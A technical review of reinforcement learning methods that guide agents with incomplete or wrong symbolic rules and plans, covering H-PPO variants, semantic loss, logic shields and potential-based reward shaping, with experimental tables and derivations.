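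Results from training language models with a teacher model support removing the guidance before training ends. *KDRL* (2025) compared three constant KL coefficients with one that fell linearly, and the falling one performed best overall. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) found that a constant guidance weight did well at first but plateaued early. The best final reward came from a weight that fell to zero about two thirds of the way through training, so that the last third used only the reward. Starting with ten times the weight lowered rewards early on. These teachers are generally competent, so the experiments measure the harm from imitating good advice for too long. The harm should be greater when the advice is wrong.

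*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) argues for weighting a teacher's influence by advantage, as H-PPO-SymLoss does with its rules. It analyzes the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's actions instead of the student's. Reducing this divergence moves the student toward the teacher's actions whether or not they improve the student's results, while an advantage-based update can let the student surpass its teacher.

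### Why full confidence becomes a hard constraint

The following table shows how the added term and the KL penalty change as η approaches 1, again with five actions and one suggestion.

| η | Reference probability of the suggestion | Reference probability of each other action | Added weight on another action's failure, uniform network | Largest β at which a right action worth 1 more can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
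| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.043 | 4.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.0097 | 20.6 | 0.22 |

At η = 0.99, a single failure of an unsuggested action has more than 20 times its normal weight in the added term. A success has no weight in that term unless the action's probability is below about 0.012. Murari and colleagues limit the overall length of each gradient, so such a failure cannot produce an arbitrarily large update, but it can still outweigh the other samples in its minibatch.

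At η = 1, the reference probability of every unsuggested action is zero. Computing such an action's ratio then requires division by zero, and a KL penalty becomes infinite for any policy that might take the action. In states where no rule applies, all the weights are zero and the reference policy is undefined. As η approaches 1, the loss pushes unsuggested actions toward zero probability after any bad result and does not reinforce them after good ones. The agent eventually stops sampling them, as it would under a hard mask.

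### Semantic loss, the method's ancestor

The idea of adding logic to a network's loss comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. They considered networks whose outputs must satisfy a logical constraint, for example that an image belongs to exactly one class. If the network gives output i the probability p_i, the semantic loss of a constraint α is

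$$L^s(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x \models X_i} p_i \prod_{i:\,x \models \neg X_i} (1-p_i)$$

Here X_i is the statement that output i is true, and x runs over every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies the constraint. The sum is the probability that independently drawn outputs satisfy the constraint. The loss is zero when this probability is one and grows as it falls. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, this is the only function that meets their axioms, so logically equivalent constraints have the same loss. H-PPO-SymLoss keeps this property because its reference policy depends only on which actions the rules entail.

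Semantic loss needs no correct answers, so it can train a network on unlabelled data. On handwritten digits with 100 labelled examples, it raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. In another test, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a grid. The share of outputs that formed a valid path rose from 7% to 70%, and the share that matched the correct path exactly rose from 6% to 29%. Satisfying these constraints more often helps a network because they are true by definition, but a rule that suggests an action may be wrong.

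Applying semantic loss directly to an agent, with the constraint that it takes a suggested action, would give a loss of −log P, where P is the total probability of the suggested actions. With one suggestion, the loss raises that action's raw score in proportion to 1 − P, regardless of what happens when the agent takes it, so the effect grows as experience lowers P. If the suggested action earns a reward of 0, the right action earns 1, and the loss has a constant weight w below 1, the best compromise between reward and loss leaves the wrong action with probability w, or a tenth of visits when w is 0.1.

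H-PPO-SymLoss differs from semantic loss, the method it derives from, mainly in multiplying the loss term by the advantage. It also uses only the action the agent took, while semantic loss adjusts the probabilities of all actions in every state. In the running example, H-PPO-SymLoss stops raising the probability of a successful suggested action at 0.60, whereas semantic loss keeps raising it until it reaches 1. These changes make H-PPO-SymLoss more tolerant of wrong rules, but they also prevent it from learning from the rules where there is no reward.

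Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, applied semantic loss more directly to policy-gradient training. Their system, PLPG, first multiplies each action's probability by the estimated chance that the action is safe and rescales the results, much as H-PPO-Product does with its multipliers. It then adds the loss −log P(safe), without weighting it by advantage. They tested PLPG on two grid games, Stars and Pacman, and on a car-racing task, using slightly noisy safety sensors that were more than 99% accurate. PLPG broke the safety constraints 51% less often than plain PPO and earned a 4.5% higher return. The best weight for the loss was generally between 0.1 and 1, and larger or smaller weights led to more violations and lower returns.

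The racing task is the closest to a test of an imperfect rule. The sensors detect grass near the car but do not account for its momentum, so an action classified as safe can still carry the car off the track. Agents with a strict shield violated the constraints 18% more often than PPO even with perfect sensors, while PLPG reduced violations by 50%. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of PLPG's two components, the action reweighting or the loss. Reweighting alone led to fewer violations than the loss alone in Stars and Pacman, but the loss alone did better in the racing task, where the safety model was incomplete.

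## How the two H-PPO methods performed with incomplete rules

Murari and colleagues published their experiments with the two methods in April 2026. H-PPO-Product, which uses the rules to reweight action sampling, did best on tasks where the first success was hard to find. H-PPO-SymLoss, which adds the rules to the training loss, did best on most of the OfficeWorld tasks but fell below plain PPO in WaterWorld. The rules used in these experiments were far more often incomplete than wrong.

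### Thirteen tasks and their budgets

The table lists the tasks, the number of training steps for each, and the parts of the task that the rules do not cover.

| Task | Million steps | Missing from the rules | Highest final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8, 1 key | 5 | nothing | all methods similar |
| DoorKey 8 × 8, 2 and 4 keys | 25 and 50 | what to do with a wrong key | both H-PPO methods |
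| DoorKey 16 × 16, 1 key | 5 | nothing | not stated |
| DoorKey 16 × 16, 2 and 4 keys | 25 and 100 | what to do with a wrong key | H-PPO-Product (4 keys) |
| OfficeWorld, coffee | 1 | nothing | H-PPO-SymLoss slightly behind the rest |
| OfficeWorld, rooms A and B | 5 | nothing | H-PPO-SymLoss |
| OfficeWorld, coffee and mail | 25 | the mail | H-PPO-SymLoss |
| OfficeWorld, rooms A, B and C | 10 | nothing | H-PPO-SymLoss |
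| WaterWorld, red–green | 5 | nothing | all methods similar |
| WaterWorld, plus blue–cyan | 10 | blue and cyan | H-PPO-Product |
| WaterWorld, plus magenta–yellow | 20 | the four added colours | H-PPO-Product |

The baselines were plain PPO and a PPO agent with extra rewards from a reward machine. Murari and colleagues tuned PPO's main settings only on the smallest tasks. For the larger ones, they changed the episode length and the number of copies of the environment running in parallel. In DoorKey, the number of copies rose from 4 to 64, and because each copy adds 128 steps to a batch, the batches grew from 512 to 8,192 steps. This design tests whether rules can save a designer from retuning PPO for larger tasks, but it doesn't show how a PPO agent tuned for those tasks would have compared.

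The paper does not report how many random seeds it used, whereas Veronese and colleagues used five for SR-DQN. Most results appear only as learning curves, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

"Sample-efficient" in the paper's title means efficient for a PPO method. On the coffee-and-mail task, SR-DQN trained for 250,000 steps and the H-PPO agents for 25 million. On the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid with four keys, the training budgets were 5 million and 50 million steps. These budgets give a sense of scale but don't measure the difference in learning speed, because an agent may learn the task long before its budget runs out.

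### DoorKey: the rules cover the decisive choice

On the small grid with one key, every method learned quickly. With two or four keys, H-PPO-Product's return rose fastest, and H-PPO-SymLoss reached the same high level later. On the 16 × 16 grid with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return. SR-DQN had done poorly on this task, although Veronese and colleagues trained on the other large maps for only 10 million steps, a tenth as many as H-PPO-Product had here.

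These results may be weaker evidence that incomplete rules are good enough than they first appear. No rule covers an agent that holds the wrong key, but that gap may not matter, because none of the agent's five actions puts a key down. Unless this version of DoorKey lets the agent swap keys, an agent with the wrong one has already lost the episode, and no rule could help it.

The outcome of an episode depends on which key the agent picks up, and the rules specify the correct one. With four keys, an agent that picks one at random loses three times out of four. Extra keys therefore make the task much harder for plain PPO, but they don't make the pickup rule less accurate.

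With several keys, though, a premature "pick up" could make the agent take the wrong key, which is worse than wasting steps, because the action takes whatever object is in front of the agent. For example, the agent could see the yellow key across the room, follow the suggestion and take a nearby blue key instead. H-PPO-Product's high returns suggest that this seldom happened, or that the grounding checks the distance.

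### OfficeWorld: a fast start and a lower plateau

In the coffee task, H-PPO-Product learned fastest and came close to the best return early on. PPO and the reward-machine agent followed closely, while H-PPO-SymLoss started slowly and ended slightly below them. When the agent had to visit rooms A and B, H-PPO-Product again led at first, but H-PPO-SymLoss finished highest.

The same pattern was stronger on the two harder tasks. H-PPO-Product rose fastest and then levelled off, at slightly above 0.65 when the agent had to deliver both coffee and mail. H-PPO-SymLoss improved more slowly and ended highest on both tasks. The reward-machine agent did moderately well but stayed below H-PPO-SymLoss.

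Murari and colleagues credit the regularising effect of the symbolic term, which they say strongly shapes the final policy. However, if the schedule reduces the term's weight Θ to zero 40% of the way through training, as seems intended, the term has no direct influence after that, so any benefit at the end must come from what the network learned earlier.

### WaterWorld: where a gap did harm

The WaterWorld rules come from the task of touching a red ball and then a green one:

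```
touch(red)   ← not touched_red, not touched_green
touch(green) ← touched_red, not touched_green
```

The harder tasks add a blue–cyan sequence and then a magenta–yellow one. The agent may interleave the sequences, so finishing red and green first is a valid plan. The rules therefore remain true, but they give no guidance once the agent has touched green.

"Touch" is not a single action. The agent can change its velocity in four directions or leave it unchanged, and some part of the system must work out which choice brings it closer to a moving red ball. Murari and colleagues call the rules high-level navigation directives but do not describe this step, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the two rules and how much from the steering.

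All methods solved the red–green task. With blue and cyan added, H-PPO-Product reached the highest return, close to 0.6, and the reward-machine agent also beat plain PPO. H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO. On the longest task, only H-PPO-Product explored well enough to reach higher returns.

Murari and colleagues suggest that changing the loss early in training may constrain exploration too much. A more specific cause may be that the added term discourages confident choices wherever no rule applies. An agent that has touched green spends the remaining half of the task in such states. Both explanations fit the results. Switching the term off wherever no rule applies would help distinguish them, but no one has published that experiment.

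The harm also seems to continue after the guidance ends. On the two-sequence task, Θ would reach zero after about 4 million steps. The agent then trained with ordinary PPO for 6 million steps, more than the total for the red–green task, and still did not catch up with the agent that had never used rules. It therefore failed to recover in final return on a task where unguided PPO learns something, even though its rules were true but incomplete.

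### How long the guidance should last

Murari and colleagues compared the decaying Θ with constant weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. High constant weights often suppressed exploration and led to worse final policies. Low weights allowed more exploration but regularised the policy less. The decaying weight gave the best balance in all three environments.

This supports removing the term, but the decaying version also had less guidance overall than the constant-weight versions. Its weight falls from 1 to 0 over the first 40% of training, so it averages 0.2 over the whole run, which is less than the smallest constant weight tested. The decaying version may have done better because the guidance ended or because there was less of it. A constant weight of 0.2 would have been the natural control.

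For H-PPO-Product, Murari and colleagues tested values of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the floor ε_f, the influence that the rules keep after the decay. Since the trust parameter λ is at most 1, the two nonzero floors multiply the odds of a suggested action by at most 1.2 and 1.4. The floor made little difference on easy tasks, although a higher floor slightly lowered the final return in the coffee task. A small permanent bias tended to help on harder tasks. Both nonzero floors improved stability and final performance on the largest DoorKey grids, the three-room OfficeWorld task and the longest WaterWorld task, but left learning speed mostly unchanged. Because most differences were small, the researchers kept a floor of zero in their main experiments.

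A designer should be careful about copying the nonzero floor. If the curves record returns during training, as learning curves usually do, the rules are still helping an agent with a floor when it earns its score, and the network might do worse without them. The floor also helped when the rules were mostly right, but a permanent bias toward a wrong action would keep hurting performance unless the network learned to cancel it.

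### Does the misleading office rule explain the plateau?

The coffee-and-mail task is the one case where the transferred rules clearly recommend the wrong thing:

```
goto(X) ← coffee(X), not HasCoffee, notHittingPlants
goto(X) ← office(X), HasCoffee, notHittingPlants
```

As with SR-DQN, the second rule sends an agent with coffee but no mail to the office too early. The agent still has the coffee when it arrives, so as soon as it steps away, the rule directs it back. Suppose the office and the mail are four cells apart in a straight corridor, and an untrained agent starts one cell from the office. Without rules, the agent reaches the mail before returning to the office one time in four. With H-PPO-Product at full strength, a step toward the office is twice as likely as a step away, and the agent succeeds only one time in fifteen.

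The false rule could explain why H-PPO-Product levelled off on the task, but there are several reasons to doubt this. The most important is that H-PPO-Product also ended below H-PPO-SymLoss on the three-room task, where no rule is false and a rule covers every room in the right order. A false rule therefore cannot be the only cause of H-PPO-Product's weaker results.

The agent may have learned to stop unnecessarily at the office on its way to the mail, but this would explain only a small gap between the two methods' plateaus. The OfficeWorld rules go back to *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's example grid, the office is three moves from the coffee machine, so going there and back adds at most six moves. If the curves show discounted return, a score of 0.65 corresponds to a route of about 40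 moves, and cutting six would raise it to only about 0.69. If the curves show undiscounted reward, six moves out of the 1,080 allowed would lower it by only 0.005.

If the 0.65 is undiscounted, it would more likely mean that about a third of the episodes failed. It could also mean that one training run in three never learned the task while the others solved it. These possibilities call for different remedies, and we can't tell which is correct without the number of seeds or the success rates.

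The guidance would end after about 10 million of the 25 million steps, leaving 15 million in which nothing pulls the agent toward the office. The false rule could still be responsible if the agent had settled into a poor policy by then and stopped exploring.

In the test of the floor, longer-lasting guidance improved the final return on the three-room task, which suggests that H-PPO-Product's problem there was losing the guidance too early. Murari and colleagues do not list the coffee-and-mail task among those that benefited. This would be expected if the false suggestion offset the good ones, but they report no harm there either.

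Walls could produce false suggestions on both tasks. SR-DQN turned "go to" into a move using only the target's direction, and in OfficeWorld an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. If H-PPO uses the same translation, even complete rules will sometimes produce a useless suggestion. But lasting guidance improved results on the three-room task, so walls probably don't explain the plateau there.

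The office rule probably slowed H-PPO-Product down but was not the main reason it levelled off. Adding the condition "HasMail" to the rule and repeating the run would show whether this is right. Better rules could have been obtained, because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' system learns an automaton of sub-goals for the coffee-and-mail task. Murari and colleagues deliberately used the coffee-only rules to test transfer from a simpler task.

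### A weak version of the reward machine

Murari and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently outperform the baselines, "including state-of-the-art reward machines". Their reward-machine agent gets a small bonus or penalty at every step, depending on whether the rules suggest the chosen action. It also gets a reward for progressing through an automaton equivalent to the rules and a penalty for going backwards. The plotted return excludes these extra rewards and penalties, so the scores are comparable.

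The bonus for each action is risky because an agent can collect it without getting closer to the goal. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 and the rules suggest "pick up" whenever a matching key is in view. An agent that stands still and tries to pick up a distant key for all 640 steps of an episode collects a discounted total of almost 1, about the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Murari and colleagues do not report the size of the bonus, so this is only a possible reason their reward-machine agent earned nothing in DoorKey with four keys.

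A bonus for obeying the rules at each step can change which policies are optimal, but a standard alternative avoids this. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues derive the extra reward from a score for each state of the automaton, in a form that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of ways to give background knowledge to agents in grid worlds, points out that with this kind of shaping, even incorrect knowledge can slow learning but cannot make a different policy optimal.

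Reward machines can also do more than add rewards. In the algorithm that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues adopt, the agent learns separate values for each state of the automaton and uses every step to update all of them. Murari and colleagues mention only the extra rewards when they describe the PPO baseline, and they do not say whether they tuned those rewards. Veronese and colleagues tried several reward sizes for their own reward-machine agent and kept the best.

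The baseline results therefore show that rewarding an agent for following imperfect rules can work much worse than using the same rules to guide its choices, but not that H-PPO beats reward machines at their best. In the coffee-and-mail task, an automaton built from the coffee rules would reward the agent for reaching the office without the mail. The baseline agent would then be trained to maximise a reward that includes this error, whereas in H-PPO-Product the same error only mildly influences which actions the agent chooses.

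### What "imperfect" means in the robustness claim

The paper's abstract says that the methods learn faster and reach higher returns than the baselines "also under imperfect symbolic knowledge". In six of the thirteen tasks, the rules cover every sub-goal. In another six, they leave something out, though the omission may be harmless in four of these, the DoorKey tasks with several keys. Only the coffee-and-mail task has a rule that is clearly false as written, although errors in the grounding may have added more false suggestions. The evidence that the methods tolerate gaps in the rules is fairly good for H-PPO-Product and mixed for H-PPO-SymLoss. The evidence that they tolerate false rules comes mainly from one task, where one method finished highest and the other levelled off.

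The word "consistently" also applies only to the better of the two methods on each task, but a designer has to choose one before training. H-PPO-Product seems the safer choice when plain PPO rarely succeeds. When PPO already finds the goal, H-PPO-SymLoss may reach a higher final return, at least in a small environment like OfficeWorld.

Murari and colleagues did not deliberately corrupt any rules or vary the share of wrong suggestions. The rules were correct on the tasks where every method learned well, so those tasks could not show whether agents recover from bad advice. A direct test would give agents false rules on these easy tasks and measure how much this delays learning. For example, the pickup rule could name a key of the wrong colour in a growing share of episodes.

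Experiments with other methods suggest that the outcome would depend on the task and on how the agent uses the advice. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes agents that began training from hand-written advice at three levels of quality. The worst version was based only on the cell directly ahead, not on what the agent was carrying, so it could recommend opening the door before fetching the key. On two simple grid tasks, bad advice slowed training, but all three versions led to similar returns within a million steps, though the advice shaped only the start of training.

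A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) had a much worse outcome. The learner had to make a short series of decisions to solve each problem, and the guidance was always wrong for three of the eight kinds of hard decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved the hard problems. Training directly on the guidance solved 12.8% of them and then stopped improving, because it reinforced the errors. A low success rate is natural when errors accumulate. If a problem required four hard decisions drawn at random, the guidance would be right about all of them only 15% of the time. H-PPO does not copy its rules in this way, but the example shows why the share of wrong suggestions matters and why they do more harm in longer tasks.

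No follow-up experiments with either H-PPO method seem to have appeared since April 2026. In May, one of the H-PPO authors presented a doctoral research plan, *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents* (Veronese, 2026). Its next steps include guidance that adapts as the policy improves. It also proposes measuring how closely a trained policy agrees with a set of rules and how many situations the rules cover. Reporting these separately would help to distinguish a rule that the agent has learned to overrule from one that never applied. The plan does not mention tests with deliberately false rules.

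## Wrong plans turned into rewards

Since 2008, Daniel Kudenko and several co-authors have given agents deliberately faulty plans, with steps that were missing, impossible, superfluous or out of order. Unlike the rules in H-PPO, the plans changed the agents' rewards rather than their action probabilities, and the agents learned by Q-learning or a closely related algorithm. Under certain conditions, such a reward cannot change which policy is best, however wrong the plan is, but the experiments show how long an agent may still take to find that policy.

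### Reward machines and the trouble with a fixed bonus

The automaton in a reward machine changes state when certain events happen in the environment, and each transition gives a reward, which may be zero. For example, three states can represent the OfficeWorld task of bringing coffee to the office. The machine starts in "no coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and moves to "done" when the agent then reaches the office, which gives a reward of 1. A plan is the simplest case, a single chain of states.

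If a designer reuses this machine for the task that also requires mail, and the agent has no other reward, the best policy is to leave the mail behind. Designers therefore usually keep the environment's own reward and add smaller rewards to it.

The obvious way to turn a plan into rewards is to give the agent a fixed bonus whenever it takes a suggested action, as in the reward-machine baseline of the H-PPO experiments. But the agent can collect this bonus without making progress. At a discount factor of 0.99, collecting a bonus of 0.01 at every step forever gives a return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as reaching the goal immediately. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recall a well-known case from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop to collect the same extra reward repeatedly.

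### Why potential-based shaping preserves the best policy

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, prevents such loops. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising the state is, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential at each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of three steps, the extra rewards add up to

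$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\right]$$

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens in an episode of n steps, where only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

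If the final state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends on the agent's starting state, not its actions, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies, even if the potential is inaccurate. The agent also no longer gains reward by looping. If it leaves a state with potential 0.5 and returns ten steps later, it loses about 0.05.

The condition on final states is easy to violate. Suppose carrying coffee in OfficeWorld has a potential of 0.5, and the designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but not on the plants, which also end the episode. An agent that fetches coffee and steps on a plant after 10 moves keeps 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.45. Reaching the goal after 100 moves is worth about 0.37, so the agent would do better to fail early. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement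 Learning...*, stress that the condition also applies when an episode times out.

Even when the condition is met, a false step in the plan can mislead the agent for a while. If the plan wrongly raises the potential from 0 to 0.5, the agent receives 0.495 at once, loses 0.005 on every step without progress, and loses 0.5 when the episode ends. The false step looks valuable at first because the agent learns about the gain immediately and about the losses only later.

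### Four faulty plans in a maze

Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, derived potentials from plans written in STRIPS, a planning language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Their agent had to bring six flags to the exit of a maze of 13 × 18 cells, divided into rooms and halls. The episode ended when the agent reached the exit, and the reward was proportional to the number of flags it brought. The potential was the number of the plan step the agent had reached. A state outside the plan was given the potential of the last plan state visited, so leaving the plan brought no penalty.

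The experiments used two learning algorithms, SARSA and DynaQ. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. DynaQ also learns a model of the environment and uses it for extra, simulated updates. In ten runs without shaping, the SARSA agent never learned to collect more than one flag. It took the flag nearest the exit route and left. With a correct plan, it learned to collect all six in some of the runs. The DynaQ agent averaged 5.4 flags without shaping and collected all six in every run with the plan.

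Grzes and Kudenko then introduced four faults:

| Fault in the plan | SARSA | DynaQ |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a direct door between two rooms | little harm | little harm |
| Relies on a door that does not exist | learning broke down | close to the best policy |
| Omits one flag | did not improve on the plan | found a better policy than the plan |
| Collects the flags in a wasteful order | did not improve on the plan | improved on it only with an added potential for each flag |

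The overlooked door did little harm because the agent earned more by using it. The plan took a detour from step 6 to step 9, while the door led there directly. Going through the door earned 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, compared with 0.93 for moving to the next planned step. With the imaginary door, the agent could not reach the next planned step, and no reward guided it toward another route.

Later papers cite this study as evidence that a flawed plan can be worse than no plan. But Grzes and Kudenko themselves concluded that plan-based shaping still did best overall when plans contained errors, though it did not always reach the optimum. For SARSA, however, outperforming the unguided agent is a low standard, since that agent found only one flag.

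Grzes and Kudenko also tested a potential, based on correct knowledge, that showed the best route from every room instead of only along one path. SARSA did worse with it than with the single plan. In the first 50 episodes of one run, the agent visited 202 combinations of room and collected flags, compared with 106 under the plan. They concluded that the agent had spread its attempts over too many promising routes, so it settled on a short route with few flags before any long route had yielded its reward.

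### Agents that correct their own plans

An agent can also use its experience to repair the plan. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko tested this in the same kind of maze in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (2013). Their longer article, *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016), describes the procedure in detail. They added nonexistent flags to the plan.

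One flag that doesn't exist can disable most of a plan. In the paper's example, the agent should fetch flag C from one room and flag A from another. Each plan state lists all the flags collected so far, so every state from step 3 to step 9 includes "has flag C". If flag C does not exist, the agent can never get past step 2, so the plan gives it no reward for fetching flag A, which does exist.

The repair works as follows:

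1. The agent records how often it has found each flag in the plan. If this confidence value falls below 0.3, it marks the flag for checking.
2. The next time the agent enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and searches the room systematically, trying every action in every cell.
3. If it finds the flag, it resets the confidence value and resumes learning.
4. If it does not, it deletes the flag from its knowledge, and the planner computes a new plan.

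A low confidence value can also mean that the agent has not yet learned to reach a real flag. The search protects against this error, so a false alarm only wastes time. The researchers counted the search steps as part of training and allowed checks only after a few hundred episodes.

They ran each test ten times for 50,000 episodes, with one, two or three false flags. Agents that could not revise the plan performed below the optimum throughout, while those that could matched agents with a correct plan after a few hundred episodes. The advantage persisted with up to eight false flags. In the 2013 tests, some plans omitted real flags instead. When an agent found one, it added the flag to its knowledge, replanned, and again caught up within a few hundred episodes.

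The unrevised agents had the same mathematical guarantee as any other agent with potential-based shaping, but they did not benefit from it within 50,000 episodes. The study did not include an agent without a plan, so it does not show whether they would have done better without one. The repair detects only flags that are absent, so a plan that lists real flags in a bad order would pass every check. The search also relies on a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier state, which a physical robot cannot do.

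### A potential that grows exponentially

Müller and colleagues (journal version 2025) asked whether shaping could work even if faulty plans were not repaired. They found a weakness in the usual potential, which rises by the same amount at each plan step. The agent loses (1 − γ)Φ on every move without progress. As the potential rises, this loss grows and the reward for the next plan step shrinks slightly.

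In a ten-step plan with a goal reward of 1, the potential rises by 0.1 per step. Moving from step 1 to step 2 earns 0.098, and each idle move afterwards costs 0.002. Moving from step 9 to step 10 earns only 0.090, and each idle move costs 0.010. The number of idle moves that use up the reward is

$$n = \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{\Phi(s_i)}{\Phi(s_{i+1})}\right) - 1$$

This gives about 68 moves after step 2 but only about 9 after step 10. If the next real sub-goal is 30 moves away, an agent late in the plan has a net loss before reaching it, and at first it learns to avoid the later steps. An unnecessary step makes this worse because it raises the potential without bringing the goal closer.

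The remedy is to multiply the potential by a constant b at each plan step:

$$\Phi(s) = R_G\,\frac{b^{\,step(s)}}{b^{\,|P|}}$$

where R_G is the reward for the goal and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. Terminal states keep a potential of zero. The ratio between neighbouring potentials is now always 1/b, so the tolerance is the same throughout the plan.

| Potential | Idle moves tolerated after going from step 1 to 2 | After going from step 9 to 10 |
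|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68 | 9 |
| Exponential, b = 1.5 | 39 | 39 |
| Exponential, b = 32 | 344 | 344 |

With b = 1.5, the first of these moves earns about 0.013 and the second about 0.323, but the penalty for an idle move rises by the same factor. b must be greater than 1/γ, or about 1.01, because otherwise even reaching a new step brings no reward. In the experiments, agents with b at or below this limit never solved the task, while larger values all worked about equally well. The researchers used b = 32.

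The experiments tested four faulty plans with tabular Q-learning, running each method ten times for 500,000 steps. They also included ASGRL, a hierarchical system that is designed for imperfect plans and learns a separate policy for each sub-goal.

| Task and fault | No plan | Linear potential | Exponential potential | ASGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario: the plan misses a hidden key and recommends a ladder that breaks after one use | solved | solved slightly sooner | solved slightly sooner | solved slightly sooner |
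| Household: the plan does not say which key opens which door | reliable in 40% of runs | reliable by the end | reliable sooner | more reliable than no plan |
| Household with ten useless extra steps | reliable in 40% of runs | never succeeded | best of all methods | slightly slower than before |
| Minecraft: the plan puts steps in an impossible order | never succeeded | one run succeeded, unreliably | all ten runs reliable after 150,000 steps | never succeeded |

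In the Minecraft task, the agent must make tools before it can harvest grass. The plan is to collect four pieces of wood and turn them into planks later, which is impossible because the agent can carry only one of each item. Exponential shaping worked because the potential depends on the furthest step reached, so the agent could skip the impossible steps and still earn a reward for later ones. ASGRL needs at least one workable sequence in the plan, which this plan lacked.

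The household task provides the clearest evidence of harm. Adding ten useless steps to the plan did not change the best policy, but the agents with the linear potential never succeeded, while 40% of the runs without a plan ended with a reliable solution. The same flawed plan gave the best results when the potential had a different shape.

A base of 32 would probably not suit a neural network. In a ten-step plan, it gives the first step a potential of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A table can store a number that small and rank actions by it, but the errors in a network's predictions would be far larger than the number itself. With a base of 1.5, the potential of the last step is only 38 times that of the first.

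### When even perfect knowledge does not help

An accurate potential can also fail to speed up learning, even when it rewards optimal moves more than all others. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, so every optimal move earned exactly zero and every other move earned less.

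It did so when all Q-values started at zero. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. If they start at 1, taking even the best move lowers its Q-value, so the agent has to try every alternative, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, taking a poor move can raise its Q-value above those of untried moves, so the agent keeps repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state to compensate for the starting values and any fixed reward per step. But this can make ending the episode too attractive. In a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per move and a discount factor of 0.95, the right constant for Q-values starting at zero was −20. Because terminal states keep a potential of zero, an agent gained about 20 by ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time. Some runs found the goal quickly, while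 others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Rules that recommend actions, such as H-PPO's, have no obvious potential that expresses them. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential from any advice, and claimed that it preserved the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. They then tested the method on a 2 × 2 grid with advice to move away from the goal, and the agent did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Nobody had noticed the problem because the original experiments used only good advice.

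When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, the agent recovered from bad advice, but good advice now slowed its learning. Their alternative, PIES, does not change the reward. The agent learns a separate value for following the advice and adds it to the Q-values when it chooses an action, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. PIES found the best policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. However, the researchers chose the schedule that worked best in each case, removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot make this choice in advance.

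*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* relaxes the guarantee of strict optimality and preserves only the agent's long-term behaviour. This leaves more freedom to design rewards that speed up learning from an approximate plan.

### What shaping does to PPO's advantages

None of the experiments with faulty plans used a policy gradient, but the algebra shows what to expect in PPO. Adding the shaping reward to the one-step forecast error gives

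$$\delta = r + \gamma\left[V(s')+\Phi(s')\right] - \left[V(s)+\Phi(s)\right]$$

Shaping PPO's reward with a plan is equivalent to adding the plan's potential, Φ, to the value function, V, because both give the same temporal-difference error. A wrong plan therefore makes the value estimate wrong, but the value network can learn to cancel Φ. The advantages are then the same as they would be without a plan.

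A correct plan loses its influence in the same way, possibly before the agent has reached the goal. How much influence it has at the start depends on λ, which controls how quickly PPO reduces the weight of later forecast errors. At λ = 1, the potentials cancel over the episode, and a shaped agent with an untrained value network gets no information from the plan about which action to prefer. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, progress on the next move raises the advantage by about 83% of the gain in potential, compared with no progress at all. If the progress comes 20 moves later, the increase is about 24% of the gain.

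The influence of a wrong plan thus fades without a schedule to reduce it, but by then the agent may have almost stopped trying the right action. An accurate value function cannot provide the experience the agent lacks with that action.

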